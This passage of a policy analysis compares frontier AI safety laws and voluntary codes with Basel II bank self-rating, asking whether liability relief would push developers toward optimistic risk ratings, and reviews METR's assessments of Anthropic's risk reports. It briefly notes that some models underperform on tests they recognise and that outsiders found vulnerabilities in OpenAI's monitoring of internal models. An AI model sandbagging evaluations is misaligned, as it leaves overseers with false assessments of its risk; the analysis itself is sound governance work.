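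All three apply their main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations and had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Such a developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. It must also follow the framework, and the state can fine it if it does not.

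| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Duties that a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

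Publishing a framework gives the developer no legal protection. Each of these laws preserves people's existing rights and remedies, so someone injured by a model can still sue even if the developer followed its framework. The laws do not make suing easier either. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

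Unlike a bank that wants to use internal ratings, a developer can write, publish and apply its framework without approval from a government agency. This is true even in New York, where the office in charge belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The bill from the New York State Senate (2026) lets that office write further rules on reporting and publication, but does not require its approval before a developer uses a framework.

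The closest these laws come to relief is the option to comply through an equivalent federal standard. Suppose a federal agency required incident reports on New York's deadlines and issued guidance on assessing catastrophic risk, but did not require audits. California and New York could let a developer follow the federal incident rules instead of their own, but the developer would still have to publish and follow a framework. Illinois could not accept the federal rules at all, because its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, as enacted) requires any substitute to include independent audits at least as strict as its own.

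If Illinois accepted a federal standard, a developer could satisfy the whole Act by meeting that standard, but breaking it would then count as breaking Illinois law. New York also requires a developer that takes the federal route to send the state a copy of each incident report. These provisions save developers some duplicate work without excusing them from the underlying duty. They give developers a mild incentive to choose the federal route but no reason to report lower risk.

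### What an Illinois auditor checks

The yearly audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough, whichever is later. The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier AI safety, and must be able to see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act.

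The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must cover the developer's internal controls, whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, and any material departures from them. Transformer noted that New York's original bill also had an audit requirement, which lawmakers removed after the industry objected.

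The audit covers compliance. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards if a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. An auditor can check that the developer ran the tests it promised, had the right staff review them and described the results accurately. The Act does not require the auditor to repeat the tests or judge whether the threshold was sensible. An auditor might still object to a conclusion that the evidence plainly contradicted, because the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, as the California and New York laws do.

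The three laws compel large developers to have a framework, so no incentive to adopt one is needed. Developers still have an incentive to report that a model has not reached a threshold, because they then avoid the cost and delay of the safeguards that would follow, and they set the thresholds themselves. This incentive already existed under voluntary frameworks, but the laws added fines for breaking a framework. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Developers can also reduce their exposure to fines by promising less in their frameworks.

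### Certification in California

Under an early version of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the Attorney General would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

This would have given developers a reason both to seek certification and to present their models as safe, since a model that looked too dangerous might not receive a certificate. Unlike under SB 3444, an outside certifier would have made the final judgement. But with several certifiers to choose from, developers could have favoured a lenient one.

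The idea of private assessors has spread beyond California. In 2026 Connecticut's General Assembly passed HB 5222, which Transformer described as a voluntary pilot programme for "Independent Verification Organizations" to assess AI systems.

### Immunity for disclosing flaws

The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, dealt more narrowly with mistakes by AI systems that professionals use. If a doctor used an AI system to help with a diagnosis and the system's mistake harmed the patient, the developer would be immune from a civil suit provided it had published technical documentation of the model and told professionals about its known limitations and failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The doctor would remain responsible for using the system with proper care.

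The bill would have given developers an incentive to make disclosures, but not to adopt a framework on catastrophic risk. Its effect on reporting would have been closer to the opposite of Basel II's, because a developer that hid a known flaw would have risked losing its immunity. That risk applied only to flaws the developer knew about, so developers could still have had a reason not to search thoroughly for flaws.

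### What signatories of the EU Code gain

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these requirements. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, at least until formal European standards replace it. The Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take into account a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

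These benefits encourage developers to sign the Code, but signing does not protect them from lawsuits by victims or remove any obligation under the Act. SB 3444 would have treated a binding commitment to the EU's safety requirements as one way to qualify for its liability shield, so signing the Code might have given a developer much more relief in Illinois than in Europe.

The Code also gives signatories an incentive to report that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one. A signatory that concludes this can skip the testing by independent outside evaluators that the Code normally requires. This saves money and time, and avoids having outsiders look for problems the developer missed.

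The exemption resembles the one in SB 3444 but is much harder to obtain. The earlier model must generally have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. There must also be no reason to think the earlier model's risks were unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. It must not introduce materially different ways of causing harm or have known differences that are likely to increase the risk. The only test in SB 3444 was whether the developer could reasonably foresee a material difference.

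Even under the Code, the developer makes many of the judgments itself. For example, it might choose between two reasonable benchmarks, one showing a small rise in a dangerous capability and the other showing none. But it has to report its reasoning to the AI Office, which can question it.

### The federal bills of late 2026

The US government has relied mainly on voluntary testing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

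Three proposals in Congress would go much further, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stricter state laws. As Transformer described them, they would impose duties on developers rather than offer relief for adopting a framework, so they would not create an adoption incentive of the Basel II kind. Their effects on reporting would differ:

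- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A developer would still have a reason to report low risk if that made the regulator less likely to block its model.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. This is the closest of the three to Basel II's supervisory approval, and the reporting incentive could be strong, because a high estimate of risk might delay or prevent a release.
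- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which should leave developers less room to understate risk. It would also make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, almost the reverse of SB 3444.

In each case, the strength of the reporting incentive would depend on how far the regulator relied on the developer's own tests.

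### Is publishing enough?

OpenAI publicly argued that SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also wanted state rules to converge on a national standard, so that developers would not face different requirements in each state. Supporters of certification argue more broadly that courts decide what a developer should have done only after someone has been hurt, and may disagree with each other. They say a developer that knows in advance which precautions will protect it has a clear reason to pay for them.

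Much of the benefit of safety testing goes to the public, as it does with banks' rating systems, so a developer may do too little testing unless someone pays or requires it to do more.

But states have since shown that they can require developers to adopt a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argued that the California, New York and Illinois laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Large developers must now publish frameworks without receiving any protection from lawsuits, which makes relief much harder to justify as a reward for publishing one. Relief could still encourage smaller developers to write a framework, or persuade large developers to accept more outside testing than the law requires.

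The main objection to SB 3444 was that it required too little of developers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, told Munis that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to the condition about intent and recklessness because companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable for the harm they cause, whatever their state of mind. She added that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had caused an AI disaster on purpose.

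Suppose a developer's published protocol calls for one day of testing for biological weapons risks. The developer runs the test, finds nothing alarming and releases the model, and criminals later use it to make a weapon that injures 200 people. In an ordinary negligence case, the victims could argue that a careful company would have tested for longer. Under SB 3444, they would have had to show that the one-day test was reckless, not just careless, because the developer had published its protocol and followed it.

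This objection applies more to the conditions SB 3444 set for relief than to relief itself. A legislature could reserve the same shield for developers that pass a demanding outside evaluation, or limit it so that careless developers remain liable, but SB 3444 did neither.

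## Would such relief push AI developers toward optimistic self-assessment?

Suppose a legislature offered a liability shield only for models that the developer had tested and rated below a danger threshold. A low rating would then be worth money to the developer, as a low PD is to a bank. Developers would probably respond much as the German banks did, though mainly with models close to the threshold. The shield would add to an existing reward, because a developer that rates a model below the thresholds in its own framework can already release it sooner and with fewer safeguards. A shield that depended only on publishing a framework would still lower ratings, but by less.

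### What a low rating is worth

The German banks' estimates of default probability were about a quarter too low, even though the banks gained very little on each loan. For a company with the median default probability, the lower estimate reduced the capital a bank needed by €0.66 to €0.90 per €100 lent. If capital costs five percentage points more than debt, this saved the bank three to five cents a year.

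An AI developer could gain far more from a single rating. Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a month, but rating it above a threshold would delay its release by three months while the developer built safeguards. A newer model will soon replace it, so the developer can't make up the lost revenue later. A rating just below the threshold is then worth $600 million to the developer.

A liability shield would add little to this. In the earlier example of a possible $10 billion incident, the shield was worth between $5 million and $50 million a year, depending on how dangerous the model was. Its value also stops growing once the damage exceeds the developer's assets. A company with $100 billion can't pay $1 trillion in damages, so a shield against such a claim saves it at most $100 billion.

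Relief from delay would tempt developers more than relief from lawsuits. If every new model needed three months of government review, and a law waived the review for models their developers rated low-risk, the waiver would be worth another $600 million in this example.

The gain also depends on what a framework requires the developer to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Mowshowitz describes version 3 of Anthropic's framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. If he is right, crossing a threshold may place little burden on Anthropic, so it may have little reason to avoid crossing one. Stricter consequences would make a high rating more useful to the public but also more burdensome for the developer to give.

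A developer can even benefit from a high risk rating, whereas a bank doesn't impress investors by reporting that its borrowers are likely to default. A model that can speed up AI research or find flaws in software is valuable as well as dangerous, so developers have mixed incentives when they rate those abilities. They have much less to gain commercially from reporting that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

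### Models close to the threshold

Under the IRB formula, every small reduction in a loan's estimated probability of default saves the bank some capital. In a safety framework, the requirements change only when a model crosses a threshold. A developer therefore gains nothing by lowering the risk estimate for a model that is clearly safe, and it can't lower the estimate enough for one that is clearly dangerous.

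For example, suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. The developer's test of this has a typical error of 10%. One developer runs the test once and reports the result, while another runs three equally good versions and reports the lowest. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chances of a rating below the threshold are:

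| True effect on the novice's chance of success | One test | Lowest of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2.2 times | 18% | 45% |
| 3 times | under 0.1% | about 0.1% |

Choosing the lowest result more than doubles the middle model's chance of escaping the safeguards but barely changes the chance for the first and last models.

An understatement of this kind may not last long. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. If each model is much more capable than the last, the next one will be too far above the threshold for a lucky test result to hide it. The developer would then have delayed the safeguards by one release, whereas a bank can keep the benefit of a low probability-of-default estimate for as long as nobody notices. But 110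 days is long enough for someone to misuse a model that should have had stronger safeguards.

Developers also write their own thresholds and can change them, whereas banks could not rewrite the IRB formula. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A change does not by itself show leniency, since the new threshold may be clearer or stricter.

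### More room for judgement than banks had

A capability score measures a source of risk, not the risk itself, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. If a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, the developer still has to judge who might misuse it, whether they could get the materials, and how well the safeguards would hold. There is little historical data to check those judgements against.

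Even the score depends on how hard the developer tries to draw out the model's abilities. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks after engineers spend a week improving its instructions and tools, and 55% after a month. If the threshold is 50%, a developer that stops after a week will rate the model below it. The developer can report its result and methods truthfully, but a criminal group with access to the model may be willing to spend the month.

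A developer that rushes its capability tests will tend to rate its models as safer than they are, even if it gains nothing by doing so. A test shows only what a model managed to do on that occasion, and more effort from the testers will usually raise the score. A bank's honest estimate of a borrower's probability of default, by contrast, may be too high or too low. Some models can also underperform on tests they recognise, as Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. A developer could add a safety margin, as Basel II required for estimates of default probability, but it would also have to choose the size of that margin.

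Results are also often ambiguous. If novices with the model do better than novices without it on three of five laboratory tasks, the developer might reasonably call the improvement either substantial or inconclusive.

### What later events can reveal

Banks learn every year how many of their borrowers defaulted, but a bank still needs about 10,000 companies to detect that its estimated probability of default is a quarter too low. Catastrophes caused by AI should be far rarer than defaults. Suppose a developer puts the chance of one at 1 in 1,000 a year when it is really 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% if the developer were right and 90% if it were wrong, so such a decade would be almost no evidence that its estimate was correct. Some harms may also leave no usable record. For example, investigators might never learn that a model had helped to plan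 an attack.

It is much easier to check what a model can do than how likely it is to cause serious harm. If a developer reports that its model can't find a certain kind of software flaw, a customer can disprove this by getting the model to find one. Bias should therefore be smallest in statements about what released models can do and largest in estimates of how likely such harm is. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to check, because outsiders can't try them.

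The fines in current state laws would do little to deter a developer that cared only about money. If a false rating is worth $600 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion to deter it. The maximum for a first violation in California, New York or Illinois is $1 million. A developer also risks its reputation and the trust of its own staff, which may matter more than the fine. But these risks mainly discourage plainly false statements, and do less to stop a developer from choosing defensible tests that favour it.

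### Does a shield for publishing leave ratings alone?

SB 3444, the Illinois bill, would have given the same liability shield to any developer that published the required documents, whatever they showed about risk. Basel II would have worked similarly if it had cut every IRB bank's capital requirement by a flat 10%. A bank would then have had a reason to seek approval for internal ratings, but no reason to lower its estimates of default probability.

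However, the shield did not cover recklessness, which usually means going ahead despite a known risk, and a report that admitted a grave risk could have become evidence of it. Suppose a model causes $10 billion of damage, and the developer's chance of having to pay for it is as follows:

| | If its report described a low risk | If its report described a high risk | Value of the low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
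| No shield | 50% | 60% | $1 billion |
| Shield except for recklessness | 5% | 45% | $4 billion |

The percentages are invented, but the difference between them reflects a real change in what victims must prove. Without the shield, they can win by showing that the developer was careless, so a reassuring report gives the developer only limited protection. With the shield, they must show what the developer knew, which makes its own report central to the case. If the chance of such an incident is 1 in 1,000 a year, the shield raises the value of a low estimate from $1 million a year to $4 million. That is much less than the gain from an earlier release, but it shows that relief can favour low estimates even when its terms don't mention them.

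A developer could get the same protection by never running the test that might give a bad result. Similarly, the bank in Leitner and Yilmaz's paper builds only a rough risk model because the regulator would see everything.

One could also argue that relief would make developers more candid. If victims can use a company's risk reports against it, its lawyers have reason to keep those reports vague. A developer that did not fear lawsuits might test more thoroughly and write down what it found. But this would work only if developers kept their protection from lawsuits even when their reports admitted a high risk, and that would protect a developer that knew of a grave danger and released the model anyway. A legislature could instead bar victims from using the report in court but leave the developer liable. Victims would then find it harder to prove their case, and some with good claims would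 lose.

### What outside reviews have found

No study of AI developers is comparable to the German one. Such a study would need ratings of the same model from several developers, only some of whom gained from a low rating, and a record of what happened afterward. The closest evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports.

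The most informative case concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models more dangerous faster than developers can prepare. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for this. The company meets it when it sees or expects capabilities improving at twice the best rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

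In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that its overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

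In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

One would expect this kind of understatement near a step. The public wording on that indicator was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3. Anthropic's private document was also less reassuring than its public one, which resembles the case of the German banks, whose interest rates suggested that they knew of risks missing from their PDs.

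Other evidence makes deliberate bias a weaker explanation. Many outsiders had expected less acceleration than Anthropic reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If experts with nothing to gain made even lower estimates, Anthropic's estimate could have been low without any incentive to make it so. Anthropic had also given METR the private report that revealed the difference.

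The true figure is also uncertain enough that an honest assessor could have put Anthropic on either side of the threshold. In a separate eleven-week assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Its main benchmark analysis gave a figure of 1.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

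Readers can't settle the question for themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

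Anthropic went further than its August report in early November, when it told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reported. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A developer determined to keep its rating low could have waited for firmer observations. But METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company selling shares has other reasons to report fast progress. Investors can sue over a misleading filing and may pay more for a company whose models are improving quickly.

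Anthropic has given its models unwelcome ratings in other areas. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as reaching the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which covers known rather than novel weapons. In its August report, it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited the company for revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

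An earlier review by METR (2026) was more critical of the evidence. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its February claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim, because evidence that emerged after the model's release supported it. In a March review of a different Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear.

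METR's published reviews of company risk reports are a narrow sample because they all concern Anthropic, and a developer that invites criticism may be more careful than one that does not. METR has worked with other developers on narrower questions. In October 2026, one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal models. Their work shows that outsiders can find weaknesses a developer has missed, but it doesn't compare the developer's risk rating with an independent one.

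METR also depends on the companies it reviews. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for, according to METR's website. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In another review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it did not do so or redact anything. Still, reviewers who rely on a developer's documents would struggle to detect a developer's attempt to mislead them.

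The reviews suggest that Anthropic's public wording has sometimes been more reassuring than its evidence justified, although METR agreed with the company's overall risk rating in both reviews of automated research. The reviews cannot show how developers would respond to legal relief, because no law was offering relief for a low rating.

### Is the parallel with Basel exact?

Pranav Mehta of MATS Research has proposed a system for frontier AI modelled on Basel III. It would cover models that developers use internally, and would require stronger safeguards for riskier ones, such as isolation from networks, limits on tools, slower deployment and independent audits. Mehta would base these requirements on three measures:

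- Effective compute-at-risk multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach, meaning how many systems and users it could affect.
- Cumulative red-team hours count the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with deeper access.
- An alignment robustness score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure and in unfamiliar situations.

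Mehta warned that developers would have an incentive to improve these scores without making their models safer. He called the parallel with banks "exact", because banks reduce their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions for their internal models. A developer could do the same with the first measure. Suppose a model has 100 units of compute, and most evaluators would give it 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach, which makes its score 40. If the developer argues for 0.6 and 0.4, the score falls to 24.

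His remedies also come from banking. Regulators would publish standard tables for setting the two factors, which would act as a floor. Developers would disclose both their own score and the standard one. Outside auditors could check the factors, with penalties for material misreporting. If regulators copied the 72.5% output floor for banks, the developer in the example could not reduce its score below 29.

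Mehta compared the second measure to a volatility haircut, a discount on the value of collateral whose price may fall. Basel II's margin of conservatism similarly grew with the likely error in a bank's estimate. Under Mehta's provisional weights, an hour of testing through an ordinary interface counts a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model. A developer with few weighted hours would need stronger safeguards, so it could no longer avoid them by testing less.

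Mehta also listed several places where the analogy with banks fails. A developer has no balance sheet of capabilities that an auditor could add up. It also doesn't face lenders that charge more as soon as its models look riskier. AI capabilities can change within weeks or a few quarters, while credit cycles last years, so supervisors have less time to act. If a dangerous model spreads, no central bank can contain the damage as it might in a banking crisis. Mehta acknowledged that his measures could therefore give false assurance, and proposed treating them as estimates that a pilot scheme would test and correct.

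"Exact" fairly describes the incentive within Mehta's own system, where every small reduction in a score could weaken the required safeguards. It fits existing safety frameworks less well, because their requirements change in steps. Mehta has no data on how developers behave, so the parallel is a prediction. The standard tables would also be weaker than the banks' standardised approach, because regulators have decades of data on loan losses but no comparable record for AI.

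Mehta's proposal could create a new problem because it defines autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far. If a rival releases a system that is twice as autonomous, an older model's autonomy factor could fall from 1 to 0.5, halving its score even though the model is as dangerous as before.

### What could weaken the incentive?

A law could require a minimum set of safeguards for every frontier model, whatever its rating, much as a leverage ratio sets minimum capital for banks. Suppose a high rating requires three months of work on safeguards, and the law makes every developer do two of those months. A low rating would then save one month instead of three, or $200 million instead of $600 million. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combined fixed safety requirements with estimates of probability. But the developer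 of a harmless model would lose $400 million for no benefit, and developers would have less reason to make their models safer. Small companies might not be able to afford the minimum.

Regulators could have several assessors rate the same model and use the average. For the model in the earlier example that makes a novice 2.2 times as likely to succeed, the chance of a rating below the threshold was 18% with one test and 45% with the lowest of three. Averaging one test from each of three assessors would cut it to about 6%, or 13% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Assessors may well make similar mistakes, as METR's staff and other outsiders did when they expected too little acceleration. Testing is also expensive. Gomez and colleagues found that audits of a model's abilities cost more, delay releases more and go out of date faster than audits of a company's security or governance. Each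 extra assessor with deep access is another route by which someone could steal the model.

Publishing the developer's internal score next to a standard one, as Mehta suggested, would take fewer resources. It would not prevent a low estimate, but readers could see how far it was from the standard and ask why. In August, Anthropic could have published the 1.97 alongside its statement that the speed-up was below two. It is hard to find a standard test that remains useful. By August, Anthropic's models scored so close to the maximum on its best task-based tests of automated research that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. Developers can also train models for a known test, and publishing detailed results may help competitors or attackers.

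A developer has less influence over an assessor it does not choose. A regulator could assign one at random from an approved list and pay it from a levy on all developers, so that leniency would not win an assessor more business. Under Illinois's audit rule, by contrast, the developer hires and pays the auditor. However, the regulator would need enough expertise to decide who belonged on the list, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Mehta also warned that a government with this much power over developers could misuse it, for example by demanding back doors or punishing companies it disliked. And assessors may learn less from a company that cooperates only because it must. According to Brinsa, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR more access than METR had expected.

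Larger penalties for understating risk would make it less profitable, but a court would have to distinguish it from an honest mistake. If courts often got this wrong, developers would have a reason to run fewer tests and write less down. A penalty for hiding a result would be easier to enforce. The developer could register its tests in advance, including how much effort it would spend on drawing out the model's abilities, and then report every result. An auditor could prove that a registered test was missing without deciding what the right rating was. Developers would lose some flexibility, since a team that discovered a better test halfway through would have to explain why it had changed its plan. Registration also would not stop a developer from choosing a weak set of tests at the start.

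Finally, a law could grant relief to developers that run specified tests, give outside assessors access and publish the findings, whatever the results. Developers would have to keep the relief even if they reported high risk, and a separate rule would have to govern whether they could release the model. Otherwise the law would protect a developer that tested carefully, found a grave danger and released the model anyway.

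Such a law would also need to define good testing. Schuett and colleagues warned that specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles are harder to enforce. They recommended starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and adding more specific rules over time. But a developer will probably want precise conditions before it relies on a liability shield, and a regulator that sets them may have to keep rewarding tests that no longer reveal much. Even with good tests, this relief would not affect the $600 million gain from an earlier release, because that gain comes from the developer's own framework.
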